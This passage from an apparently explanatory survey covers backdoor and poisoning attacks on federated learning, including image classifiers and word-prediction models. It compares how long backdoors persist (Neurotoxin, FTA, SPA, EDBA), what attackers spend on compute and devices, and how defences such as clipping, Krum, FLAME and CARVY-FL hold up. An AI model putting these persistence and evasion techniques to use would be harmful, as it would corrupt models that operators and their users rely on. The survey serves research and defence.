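Ordinary training took 250,000 steps over 500 rounds, since the server picked ten clients per round and each made 50 steps. Training the triggers increased the total number of steps by almost half. Each compromised client made 4,000 steps for the triggers, compared with the roughly 2,500 steps of ordinary training it could expect to do over the 500 rounds.

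An entire run took 10.15 hours on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card, and 11.5 hours in another timing of the same set-up. If all steps take equally long, the triggers take up about 3.3 hours of the shorter run, or 6.6 minutes per compromised client. The preparation could probably be shorter, because Hao and colleagues found that the number of passes between exchanges made little difference.

This attack depends even less on malicious updates than DOPA does. Hao and colleagues tested the finished triggers on a model trained without any attack, and the triggers worked 77.39% of the time, compared with 88.83% on the backdoored model. Planting the backdoor added only about 11 percentage points. Even without malicious updates, the attacker needs a nearly finished model and suitable data for the triggers. In the experiment, 30 clients supplied that data.

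### An attack policy learned in simulation

The attack in *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) requires the largest one-time computation. Most attacks use fixed settings, such as the share of poisoned images and the number of training steps. In this attack, the attacker learns which settings to use in each round through reinforcement learning, which improves decisions by trial and error.

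A real training run gives the attacker too few rounds to learn by trial and error, so it builds a simulation. The simulation uses the attacker's own data in place of the honest clients' data and copies the server's aggregation rule and defence. In each simulated round, the attacker chooses its settings and receives a score for how well the resulting model does both the ordinary task and the backdoor task. Over many rounds, it learns a policy, a rule that picks settings based on the state of the global model and the number of malicious clients in the round.

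The attacker trained the policy for 80,000 steps. If each step simulates one round, that equals 160 complete runs of 500 rounds. In the experiment, the server picked 10 of 100 clients per round and each client made one training step, so the simulation would take about 800,000 client training steps. The real training on CIFAR-10 lasted 1,000 rounds and took 10,000 client training steps.

Hao and colleagues' runs took about a tenth of a second per step. At that speed, adjusted for the larger batches in the simulation, 800,000 steps would take roughly 56 hours on the same card. Li and colleagues used an older card, a Tesla P100, which would probably take longer.

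With five malicious clients out of 100, the attack reached a success rate of almost 100% within 100 rounds against both Krum and the median. But the attacker knew which defence the server used, how many clients there were and how they trained. When the attacker wrongly assumed plain averaging and the server clipped large updates, the attack failed. An attacker who guesses wrong therefore wastes all the preparation, and preparing for several possible defences may require running several simulations.

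### Preparation, turns and deadlines

An attacker can finish the extra computation before the server picks a malicious client only if that computation doesn't require the current global model.

| Attack | Preparation | Extra work at each turn |
|---|---|---|
| FTA | None required | Train the generator on the current model |
| Venomancer | None required | Train the generator on the current model |
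| A3FL | None required | Optimise the patch on the current model |
| IBA | Train the generator between turns | Little, if the generator is ready |
| Multi-target attack | Train ten triggers once | None beyond ordinary training |
| Reinforcement learning | Train the policy once | One additional honest training run |

CollaPois also does most of its computation once, when it trains its model X in advance. So does the attack that uses a diffusion model to supply fake clients with data.

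The attacker can prepare on their own computers for as long as necessary, but their work during each round they join has to finish before the server stops accepting updates. If the shortest training runs on phones (500 rounds) take one day and the longest (10,000 rounds) take ten, a round lasts about one and a half to three minutes. A3FL's 179 seconds on CIFAR-10 would fill such a round even on a desktop graphics card.

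A phone is much slower than the card used to time FTA. If it were 50 times slower, training the generator on CIFAR-10 would take three minutes instead of 3.6 seconds. An honest phone with few images finishes training early, but a generator that always trains on 1,024 images takes just as long on that phone as on one with plenty of data. If the generator used only 32 images and the time fell in proportion, the three minutes would drop to about six seconds.

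Late updates increase the number of clients the attacker needs. If the server discards half of the attacker's updates for missing the deadline, the attacker needs twice as many clients to deliver the same number of updates.

An attacker who fully controls a phone can avoid this by sending the global model to its own server, computing the update there and returning it through the phone, which then does almost no computing. The ResNet-18 model in many of these experiments has about 11 million parameters, or roughly 45 megabytes at the usual four bytes each, so the transfer takes seconds on good wi-fi. However, the attacker needs a server that stays in contact with all its clients, which is the weakness that Mouri and colleagues point out.

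An attestation system like Sentinel would prevent this, because the update has to come from training on the device. The multi-target attack might still work, since its clients do ordinary data poisoning once the triggers are trained. But to train the triggers, the attacker would first need a copy of the global model outside the protected software.

The deadline matters much less when the clients are institutions, because they run on servers. An operator with a few dozen partners also has less reason to discard a slow one.

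### Computation compared with the price of clients

FTA's measured overhead on CIFAR-10 is 4.27 seconds per turn, the difference between 18.38 and 14.11 seconds. Over the 100 turns allowed in FTA's persistence test, this adds up to 427 seconds, or about seven minutes on a graphics card. The next table estimates the other attacks' overhead in the same way, assuming any card rents for $1 per hour.

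| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Basis | Time on a graphics card | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 100 turns, measured | 7 minutes | $0.12 |
| A3FL | 100 turns, measured | 5 hours | $5 |
| Multi-target attack | Once, share of a measured run | 3.3 hours | $3.30 |
| Reinforcement learning | Once, estimated from steps | 56 hours | $56 |

To get 100 turns in 1,000 rounds of the million-phone system, an attacker would need 1,000 phones. At $25 each, they would cost $25,000, about 200,000 times the price of FTA's extra computing. Even the reinforcement-learning simulation costs only about as much as two phones. If cards cost ten times as much to rent, the phones would still cost far more than the computing.

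The multi-target attack's computing cost grows with the number of compromised clients, because each one trains triggers on its own data. The cost is about 11 cents per client, which is negligible next to a $25 phone but about a tenth of the price of a $1 hijacked device. Computing can become the main expense if the attacker emulates fake clients for almost nothing.

Attackers who have to pay for real devices can save money by doing more computation instead of adding clients, as long as their updates arrive on time. If late updates forced the attacker in this example to double its phones, the extra phones would cost $25,000. Doing A3FL's computation on a rented card instead would cost about $5.

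## How many rounds the attack must be kept up

An attack takes little computing, but the attacker may have to repeat it for a long time. Honest clients keep training after the attack, and their updates gradually remove the backdoor. To preserve the backdoor, the attacker has to keep its clients running, replace the ones it loses and send new malicious updates for as long as training continues.

How long a backdoor must last depends on when the operator releases the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well in even a single round, just as a software flaw is dangerous even if someone later fixes it. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) argue in *Neurotoxin* that the backdoor must last longer, because training usually continues after the attacker's last turn and a backdoor that fades quickly may be gone before the operator deploys the model.

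### Why honest updates erase a backdoor

Zhang and colleagues explain why a backdoor fades with a simplified case in which it depends on one parameter. Suppose the attacker has moved that parameter from 3.0 to 3.5. Honest clients, unaware of the backdoor, adjust the parameter whenever that helps with the ordinary task. If their combined updates lower it by 0.1 per round, the backdoor is gone after five rounds. If the ordinary task doesn't use the parameter, it stays at 3.5.

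A backdoor depends on many parameters, and each round of honest updates may disturb some of them. If each of these rounds had a 5% chance of erasing the backdoor, the backdoor would have a 60% chance of surviving ten rounds and an 8% chance of surviving 50.

After the single-round attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the success rate fell from almost 100%, faster for some backdoors than for others. In the word-prediction task, backdoors faded sooner if they began with a common phrase, such as "like driving", or ended with a rare word, such as "Jeep". Even the example with "like driving" and "Jeep" worked for more than 20 rounds. Triggers made of rare words lasted longer because 94% of the model's parameters are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own text.

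The accuracy of the image backdoors fell soon after the attack and then recovered. Bagdasaryan and colleagues think this happened because the attacker trained in small steps and found a backdoored model, while very similar models lacked the backdoor. Honest clients took larger steps and moved the global model away from the attacker's, but later training often led back to a model with the backdoor.

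How long a backdoor lasted also depended heavily on when it was planted. In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted very early disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. Early in training, all clients are learning the same common patterns, so their combined update is large and overwrites the backdoor. Later, their updates mostly reflect peculiarities of their own data and largely cancel out. The rounds after 1,000 make up 90% of the run, so an attacker who can't choose when the server picks its client will usually be picked then.

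### How Neurotoxin makes a backdoor last

Neurotoxin places the backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom change. It relies on the fact that a small share of the parameters accounts for most of the size of an average honest update. The malicious client goes through these steps:

1. It takes the combined update from the previous round as a guide to what honest clients will change next.
2. It marks the parameters that changed most.
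3. It trains on poisoned data but cancels any change to the marked parameters.
4. It sends the resulting update to the server.

A client that the server picks only occasionally has no recent update from which to estimate the honest clients' changes. When Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) tested Neurotoxin under random selection in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, they estimated those changes from the attacker's own clean data instead, which takes extra local computation. Qiao and colleagues found that a round of Neurotoxin took about twice as long as honest training.

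Zhang and colleagues compared a basic attack with Neurotoxin on word prediction with 8,000 clients, 10 of them in each round. They gave the attacker at least 40 rounds, because the basic attack needed that many to reach 100% success on all its triggers. Once the attacker stopped, the basic attack's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. Neurotoxin's stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. This is one of their best results. Across ten tasks, they say Neurotoxin generally doubles how long the backdoor lasts.

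The paper defines lifespan, its measure of persistence, in two different ways. The text defines it as the time until the success rate first drops below 50%, but the formula gives the last round in which the rate is above 50%. The two values could be far apart for a backdoor whose success rate dips and recovers, as it did for the 2018 image backdoors.

Qiao and colleagues compared FTA, their attack with a trigger generator, with Neurotoxin and the basic attack. Each attacker had a client in up to 100 rounds and stopped early if its success rate reached 95%. On Fashion-MNIST after 500 rounds, the success rate was 82% for Neurotoxin, 73% for FTA and 12% for the basic attack. On Tiny ImageNet, FTA kept a rate of 37% and the basic attack 5%. Neurotoxin again did better than FTA, but the paper's wording is unclear and its rate could be anywhere between 50% and 82%.

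These runs lasted 500 rounds in total, so the attackers had probably been absent for only about 400. Even so, FTA lasted much longer than the basic attack, although it wasn't designed for persistence. A likely reason is that its triggers imitate the features of a real class, and honest clients keep training the model to recognise those features.

### Simulating future rounds

Wen and colleagues have the attacker predict how honest clients will change the model after the attack. The malicious client simulates several future rounds, using its own data in place of the other clients' data. It then adjusts its update so that the backdoor still works at the end of each simulated round. If M is the model that the client sends and G₁ to Gₖ are the global models after each of the next k rounds, the client solves:

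minimise over M: Σ [L_backdoor(Gᵢ) + L_ordinary(Gᵢ)], for i = 1 to k

Each L is a loss on either triggered or ordinary examples. G₁ is the average of M and the simulated honest models, and each later Gᵢ comes from further simulated training, so every Gᵢ depends on M.

The client has to repeat the simulation every time it adjusts M. Simulating five rounds with ten users each takes 50 local training runs. This fits on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory but is much slower than the basic attack. Wen and colleagues suggest that the attacker could use faster hardware than the slowest devices the server accepts.

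In the main tests, the attacker had 50 or 100 turns at random points in the first 500 of 2,000 rounds. In the single run that Wen and colleagues highlight, the attacker had 100 turns, and the success rate at the end of training was 60%, compared with 20% for the basic attack. The table gives the success rate after the attacker's last turn, averaged over five runs per task.

| Task | Turns | Simulated future rounds | Basic attack |
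|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uneven data | 100 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-10, even data | 100 | 80.6% | 59.4% |
| Word prediction | 50 | 31.3% | 11.0% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 100 | 29.9% | 26.9% |

The method almost tripled the success rate for word prediction but made little difference for tweets. In the same study, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted longer than the basic attack's but took many more turns to plant, so the turns an attack saves after planting can be offset by the extra turns needed to plant it.

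### Spreading the trigger over more rounds

*Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds on DBA, an attack in which each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger. The new attack divides the trigger into four blocks and gives each malicious client a different combination of one, two or three blocks. There are 2⁴ − 2 = 14 combinations, so the attack uses 14 of the 100 clients. Each sends one enlarged update, and the attack takes 14 rounds in total. The attacker uses the complete trigger only after the backdoor is in place.

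After another 120 rounds of honest training, the attack's success rate was 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs. DBA's rates were 64.6%, 70.7% and 1%. But DBA used only four clients and attacked in only four rounds. Liu and colleagues kept the total number of altered pixels equal, which does not make up for that difference.

They also ran DBA over 14 rounds. With four clients, the backdoor lasted longer than it had after a four-round attack, but with 14 clients the results were mixed. Part of the new attack's advantage therefore comes from attacking in more rounds, which fits Lian and colleagues' finding that one client attacking four times did nearly as well as four clients attacking once.

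The attacker would struggle to achieve this schedule if the server selected clients at random. If the server picked 10 of the 100 clients per round, it would take about 31 rounds on average to pick all 14 malicious clients at least once, and their earliest updates would have started to fade by then.

### SPA and EDBA

*SPA* describes an attack that trains the model to give triggered images the same internal features as images of the attacker's chosen class. In the main test, the attacker controlled one of 100 clients, and the server picked it about ten times between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. The attack's final success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.9%, compared with 67% for a basic attack and 64% for Neurotoxin.

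The persistence test used three malicious clients, which would get about 30 turns in the same 100 rounds. The success rate then stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds, until the experiment ended, so the backdoor might have lasted longer. The backdoor also persisted in another test, where a single client attacked in ten consecutive rounds. All these attacks started after 2,000 rounds of honest training, when backdoors fade slowly. FTA's attack on Fashion-MNIST started at the beginning of training, so its lower figure does not show that FTA is less persistent than SPA.

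*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* presents EDBA, an attack that adjusts the trigger to maximize the difference between the model's outputs for the same image with and without it. This is meant to separate the backdoor from the ordinary task, so that honest training on that task has little effect on the backdoor.

In one paper's tests, 10%, 15% or 25% of the 200 clients were malicious. The server picked 10 clients per round, so the attacker had an average of 1, 1.5 or 2.5 clients in each round. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack worked well at 10% and approached 100% success at the two higher shares. The paper concludes that honest training cannot remove the backdoor once the malicious share passes a small threshold. But the malicious clients stayed in the system throughout, so they could keep renewing the backdoor.

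In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the attackers left after 400 rounds, and the backdoor remained stable for more than 1,000 rounds. If 10% of clients were malicious, they would have taken part about 400 times before leaving. When one malicious client took part only 20 times, once every ten rounds for 200 rounds, EDBA still reached a success rate of 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 90.9% on Tiny ImageNet.

Part of this long survival may not depend on malicious updates, because some optimised triggers fool models that nobody has attacked, and honest training doesn't necessarily remove that weakness. DOPA's trigger worked about half the time on such a model. This may help explain why Qin and colleagues found that DOPA, with one malicious client, stayed close to 100% success for 2,000 rounds under two defences. SPA also searches for weaknesses already present in the global model, so they could account for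 some of its 900 rounds.

### Exchanging clients for time

An attacker with fewer clients can wait longer for the same number of turns. Half the clients need twice as many rounds.

In the million-phone system, one of 1,000 malicious phones gets a turn every ten rounds on average, so ten turns take about 100 rounds. With 500 malicious phones, ten turns take about 200. Using 500 fewer phones saves the attacker $12,500 at $25 each, but the extra 100 rounds add two and a half to five hours at one and a half to three minutes per round.

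But this exchange works only if the effects of the turns add up. Suppose each malicious update adds one unit of strength to the backdoor, and honest training halves the total every h rounds. If turns arrive every g rounds, the strength just after a turn approaches a maximum of:

1 / (1 − 2^(−g/h))

The table gives this maximum for two speeds of fading.

| Phones | Rounds between turns | Rounds for ten turns | Maximum if strength halves every 10 rounds | Maximum if it halves every 100 rounds |
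|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 2.0 | 14.9 |
| 500 | 20 | 200 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| 250 | 40 | 400 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

If the backdoor needs a strength of 1.5 to work and halves every ten rounds, the attacker with 1,000 phones reaches that strength on its second turn. The attacker with 500 phones never reaches it, because most of the effect of each update fades before the next one arrives. If the strength halves only every 100 rounds, 250 phones are enough.

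The maximum depends only on the ratio of g to h, so making the backdoor last twice as long has the same effect as doubling the number of clients. In practice, turns arrive irregularly, and about one gap in seven is more than twice the average, so an attacker would need some margin.

In the word-prediction tests, the basic attack's backdoor fell below 50% accuracy after 11 rounds, and Neurotoxin's after 67. As a rough estimate, an attacker would need about 900 phones in the million-phone system to get a turn every 11 rounds on average. Getting a turn every 67 rounds would take about 150 phones, which saves about $19,000. Both phone counts could be too low, since a single turn may not restore a backdoor that took 40 turns to plant.

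Waiting can work in practice. The lone client in Neves's test ended with high success rates even though its backdoors faded between turns. But most persistence tests gave the attacker turns much more often. The last column of the next table shows how many phones an attacker would need to control in the million-phone system to get turns at the same rate.

| Attack | Attacker's turns | Success after the attack | Phones for the same rate |
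|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, word prediction | At least 40, one per round | Above 50% for 67 rounds | 10,000 |
| FTA, Fashion-MNIST | Up to 100, one per round | 73% after about 400 rounds | 10,000 |
| Wen and colleagues | 100 in 500 rounds | 60% after 1,500 rounds | 2,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 14 in 14 rounds | 79.5% after 120 rounds | 10,000 |
| SPA | About 30 in 100 rounds | Above 90% for over 900 rounds | 3,000 |

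The attacks have different tasks and starting points, so the table is not a ranking of them. The numbers of phones also match only how often the attacker gets a turn, and an update has less effect in a round with more participants unless the attacker enlarges it.

If a backdoor survives for a long time, the attacker should be able to spread the turns out. If SPA's 30 turns had the same effect over 900 rounds as over 100, the attacker would need about 330 phones instead of 3,000. The SPA tests did not cover this case.

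### Institutions that never have to wait

An attacker who controls an institution in a cross-silo system takes part in every round and can renew a backdoor at any time. The recurring burden is maintaining access to that institution.

Attacking in every round may even make the backdoor fade sooner. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) simulated four agencies that trained a model to detect crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One compromised agency labelled such incidents as normal if they happened in low light. Like Neurotoxin, the attack changed only parameters that training rarely updates.

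Under plain averaging, continuous attacks made the model miss up to 77% of low-light incidents, compared with up to 57% for occasional attacks. But in the version that changed the fewest parameters, the miss rate fell below 25% for good after 53 rounds with continuous attacks and after 250 rounds with occasional ones. Across all versions, occasional attacks kept the miss rate above 25% for an average of 336 rounds. Kaur and colleagues suggest that a backdoor planted gradually is harder for honest updates to dilute. However, 25% is a low threshold, since a model that hadn't been attacked would also miss some incidents in dark footage.

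## How defences change the number of clients needed

Many of the lowest client counts come from tests in which the server simply averages the updates it receives. A defence can weaken malicious updates, reject them, or remove the backdoor afterwards, so that the attacker needs more clients or rounds. Some defences instead let the attacker succeed with fewer. Defences also reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and add computation on the server.

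### Norm clipping

Suppose a server gives n updates equal weight, and the attacker wants to move the global model a distance D to a backdoored model. Model replacement does this with a single update of length n × D. If the server shrinks every update to a maximum length M, one client can move the model by no more than M/n. The attacker then needs at least this many malicious updates:

n × D/M

If each round averages updates from 100 clients and the size of each update is limited to 5, one update moves the model by at most 0.05. To move the model a distance of 0.5, the attacker needs ten updates that all point the same way, and more in practice, because honest updates pull the model back.

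An attacker would have to control 100,000 phones to expect ten malicious clients in a single round of the million-phone system. With 10,000 phones, it could expect to send ten malicious updates over ten rounds, and with 1,000 phones, over 100 rounds. Spreading the updates over more rounds assumes that the backdoor does not fade in the meantime.

Clipping also changes how to convert results from one system to another. Results for model replacement depend on how often the attacker has a client in a round. A clipped update keeps its small weight in the average, so results under clipping depend instead on the malicious share of the whole population.

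*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* tested clipping with one attacker in every round of 30 clients, which corresponds to controlling 33,000 of a million phones. The attacker knew the limit on update length and trained its update to stay within it. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. This limit did not affect most honest updates, because in most rounds 90% of them were shorter than 2.

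A limit of 5 did not stop the attack, but also adding a little random noise weakened it and reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. The amount of noise is uncertain because the text gives 0.025 as the variance, while a graph labels 0.025 as the standard deviation, which would mean about six times less noise.

A year earlier, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found clipping and noise less effective. In their word-prediction test, the attack still worked under both measures when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round. With the limit on update size set at 15, five of their ten backdoors needed a larger update than the server allowed, but some of the others worked very well. With stronger noise, the attack still succeeded 25% of the time. Tighter limits and still more noise stopped the attack but also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its normal task.

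These results conflict less than they seem to. The attacker controlled 5% of the clients in a round in 2018 and 3.3% in 2019, and the 2019 study deliberately gave honest clients correct examples that worked against the backdoor. The limits of 15 and 3 applied to different models, so neither shows what limit would suit another model. According to the 2019 study, its attack might also not be the best one possible under a limit. In 2025, *Hammer and Anvil* reported that a better-informed attacker with one client out of 20, again 5%, could defeat any limit that left the model usable.

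The number of clients needed also depends on the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the enlarged updates for five versions of one trigger sentence, which ranged in length from 26.7 to 89.5. If a defence limited each update to a length of 15, the attacker would need at least two clients in the same round for the shortest and at least six for the longest. In another test, five malicious clients in a round of 100 reached a success rate of 50% with updates of normal size.

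### Krum

A plain average of n updates gives each a weight of 1/n, while Krum gives all the weight to the single update it keeps. If Krum picks a particular malicious update with probability p, the update's expected weight is p. Krum therefore makes the attack harder if p is below 1/n and easier if p is above it.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that the Krum defence can reduce the number of clients an attacker needs. Late in training, honest updates scatter widely around the current global model, and Krum tends to choose a model close to the centre, where a backdoored model can also lie. In a test with 1,000 clients in one round, Krum was very likely to choose the attacker's model even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of the clients. The attacker also did not need a large update, because Krum does not average the chosen model with any others.

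Krum does much better against attackers who don't plan for it. When Dao and colleagues had malicious clients train on poisoned data without knowing the server's defence, Krum cut the success rate of a fixed patch on CIFAR-10 from 58.2% to 5.1%. But when the malicious clients sent enlarged updates in a single round, the success rate under Krum was 75.8%, because those updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, and Krum selects updates that are close to others. Krum does not always fail in this way, since the same attack had a success rate of only 0.6% on handwritten characters.

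### Eight aggregation rules under the same attacks

The Krum results come from a benchmark in which Dao and colleagues ran attacks and defences under the same conditions. For CIFAR-10, the attacker controlled 10 of 100 clients, and an average of one took part in each round. The attack started on a fully trained model and lasted 300 rounds, and 300 rounds of honest training followed.

The table shows the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The fifth column gives how many rounds the fixed patch's success rate stayed above 50% after the attack ended. The accuracy and timing figures appear to be for CIFAR-10 as well.

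| Aggregation rule | Fixed patch | A3FL | IBA | Rounds the patch lasted | Accuracy without an attack | Time to combine updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100% | 263 | 74.8% | 0.35 s |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 90.0% | 100% | 127 | 73.3% | 0.40 s |
| Median | 59.5% | 98.9% | 100% | 6 | 54.1% | 0.33 s |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100% | 100% | 20 | 70.8% | 0.36 s |
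| Geometric median | 81.0% | 99.4% | 100% | 70 | 68.9% | 0.39 s |
| Krum | 5.1% | 31.9% | 100% | 0 | 68.2% | 0.44 s |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100% | 100% | 30 | 10.2% | 0.58 s |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 97 | 27.9% | 0.37 s |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. The robust learning rate adjusts or reverses the change to a parameter depending on how much clients agree on its direction.

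Norm clipping barely helped against this attack, in which malicious clients sent many ordinary-sized updates, but it cut the success rate of an attack using enlarged updates in a single round from 99.4% to zero. These results are consistent with how clipping works. It limits the size of each update, but an attacker with enough clients can still send many small ones.

Only Krum and the robust learning rate greatly reduced the success of the fixed patch, and the robust learning rate made the model almost useless. FoolsGold left the model no more accurate than guessing among ten classes. The median reduced accuracy by about 21 percentage points without lowering any of the three success rates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw a similar problem in word prediction, where a median-based rule reduced accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present.

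The patch did better under the trimmed mean, the geometric median and FoolsGold than under plain averaging, but it also faded much sooner. The server's learning rate may explain part of this. Dao and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the defences that use it, and found that under plain averaging a low rate makes a model slower both to learn a backdoor and to forget it. A model trained under a rule that ignores this rate would do both faster.

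IBA, which trains a trigger generator, reached 100% under seven of the eight rules. Its triggers fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any client sent a malicious update. A server can't remove that part of the attack by filtering updates.

The defences added at most 0.23 seconds of computing time per round to plain averaging, but only ten clients took part in each round. Krum compares every pair of updates, which makes 45 comparisons for ten clients and 499,500 for 1,000. If the 0.09 seconds Krum added to each round all went on comparisons, a round of 1,000 clients would take about 17 minutes, although a server could split the work among several machines.

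Dao and colleagues also tested defences that try to identify and discard malicious updates. Multi-Krum was the most accurate and reduced the fixed patch's success rate to 12.2%, but the researchers gave the server the number of malicious updates in each round. BackdoorIndicator cut A3FL's success rate to 17.2%, but its false-positive rate was 99.1% in rounds with no attacker.

Several earlier claims did not hold up in these tests, including the claim that the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) beats a single complete trigger. With random selection and the same number of trigger pixels, DBA reached 37.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for the complete trigger, and 0.2% on handwritten characters, compared with 65.2%. DBA did better when all the attackers took part together, as in the original study.

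Neurotoxin's backdoors were less durable when each malicious client had its own data instead of a shared dataset. Its original tests also used the same data to train the backdoor and to measure it, so the published lifespans may be too long. The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to avoid detection, also contained a mistake that made one defence look much weaker than it was.

All these tests fix the number of malicious clients and measure the success rate, so they don't show whether a share smaller than 10% would have been enough.

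### An attacker who knows the defence

*Hammer and Anvil* measures the number of malicious clients needed to make a defence fail. It simulates 20 clients and increases the number of malicious ones until the defence fails, up to eight. A defence appears to count as having failed when the attack success rate exceeds 50%.

The attacker in these tests knows the aggregation rule and its settings, and sees every honest update before sending its own. It uses this knowledge to choose the strongest update that the defence will accept. Real attackers would rarely know so much, so they would probably need more clients.

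The paper divides defences into two types by how far a malicious update lies from the honest ones. "Anvil" defences, such as clipping and Krum, limit or reject distant updates. An attacker can get past them by making a smaller change. "Hammer" defences remove backdoors from the finished model by training it further on clean data. This works on weak backdoors, but strong ones survive unless the extra training also damages the model.

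If the anvil stops every change larger than δ₁ and the hammer removes every change smaller than δ₂, only changes between δ₂ and δ₁ can succeed. When δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁, the attacker has no range of changes left to use. The paper supports this conjecture with experiments but does not prove that any pair of defences achieves it.

The next table gives the results for CIFAR-10. FLAME groups updates by direction, discards the outliers, clips the rest and adds noise. Multi-Metrics scores updates using three measures of distance and keeps the best 30%. Median of means averages the updates within random groups and takes the median of those averages.

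| Defence | Malicious clients needed | Success rate | Clients needed after clean training | Success rate after clean training | Accuracy after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 1 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
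| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

If the clients were 20 banks, an attacker could defeat either Krum or clean training alone by compromising one bank, but would have to compromise more than eight to defeat the two combined.

The three strongest combinations also held on non-IID data and on handwritten digits. But calling Multi-Metrics "unbroken" is generous, because the trigger still worked about a third of the time, which would be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The paper claims that its attacks break 13 existing defences with at most four clients, but it tested only seven defences and extrapolates to the others because they work in similar ways.

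Without a defence, ordinary accuracy was 83% to 85%, so the strongest combinations lowered it by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points. The server also needs clean data of its own. In the experiments, it made 100 passes over 2,000 images, slightly fewer than the average client held. This took as much work as 83 passes over an average client's data. A few banks could perhaps agree on a shared test set. Clean data is harder to find for private messages on phones, and Dao and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that the server has any.

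### FAROS and FedSurrogate

Two defences from 2026 try to detect malicious updates without any clean data on the server. *FAROS* exaggerates the largest changes in each update to make a hidden backdoor stand out more. It finds a core group of clients whose updates are most alike and keeps the updates closest to that group's average.

In a simulation with 200 clients and 20 per round, *FAROS* reduced the success rate of model replacement on CIFAR-10 from 65.2% to 0.5%, with almost no change in accuracy. Against a stealthier attack based on rare images, it reduced the success rate from 63.7% to 2.7% (4.7% in the paper's text) and accuracy from 88.2% to 85.9%. The paper is also inconsistent about how much server time increases over plain averaging, giving 3% in a table and 14% in the text.

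*FAROS* proves no guarantee. It takes its attack settings from an earlier defence and does not state the share of malicious clients it tested, so the low attack success rates it reports can't be converted into a number of clients. It also requires an honest majority in each round, which is stricter than an honest majority of the population. If 40% of the 200 clients were malicious and the server picked 20 at random each round, at least half of those picked would be malicious in about 23% of rounds.

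*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) looks for the few layers of the model on which clients' updates disagree most, since a backdoor tends to be concentrated there. The server groups clients by their updates to those layers, then checks its decisions against the clients' behaviour in earlier rounds. It replaces the suspect layers of a suspicious update with those of a similar trusted client and gives the result less weight, rather than discarding the whole update.

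The main tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. The measured tolerance is therefore 20%, both of the population and of each round. The method assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, but it comes with no proof. On CIFAR-10, it cut the average success rate of three attacks from 81.9% to 1.8%, while accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.7%.

Abacha and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid rejecting honest clients. On CIFAR-10, their method wrongly flagged at most 9.1% of the 16 honest clients per round, or one or two clients. FLAME wrongly flagged 31.9%, or about five clients, and its accuracy was 83.3%.

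FLAME shows how much a defence's reputation depends on the test:

- Abacha and colleagues found that it caught nearly all malicious clients on CIFAR-10 and kept the success rate around 2%.
- Dao and colleagues found that it caught 11.5% of the malicious updates carrying a fixed patch. The success rate was 84.2%, higher than with no defence.
- In *Hammer and Anvil*, two clients out of 20 were enough to defeat it.

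One possible reason is that malicious clients in the *FedSurrogate* tests made five passes over their data while honest clients made two, which may have made the malicious updates easier to recognise. The attackers also did not adapt to the defence. The attack success rates reported against FedSurrogate come from the same tests, so a better-informed attacker might achieve higher ones.

### A guarantee based on voting

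*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that allows a proof. The server divides the clients into groups, and each group trains a separate model. When someone uses the system, all the models vote on the answer.

The proof assumes the worst, that one malicious client completely controls its group's vote. It can then take one vote away from the correct answer and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by two. The answer is therefore safe from m malicious clients, whatever they do, if:

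Votes for the correct answer − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2m

A tie-breaking rule can change the left side by one. If 15 of 20 models vote for the correct label and 3 vote for the runner-up, the gap is 12 and six malicious clients cannot change the answer. The share of test inputs that pass this check is the accuracy the system guarantees against m malicious clients.

CARVY-FL mixes clients with different kinds of data in each group, so that every model learns about more classes, to try to widen the gap. In experiments, the system tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients as it did with random grouping, although this improvement, unlike the voting rule, has not been proved.

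The proof also assumes that the groups are fixed, but CARVY-FL forms them from the clients' first updates. A malicious client could in principle influence which honest clients are grouped together, and Nakada and colleagues only partly tested the effect of such placement.

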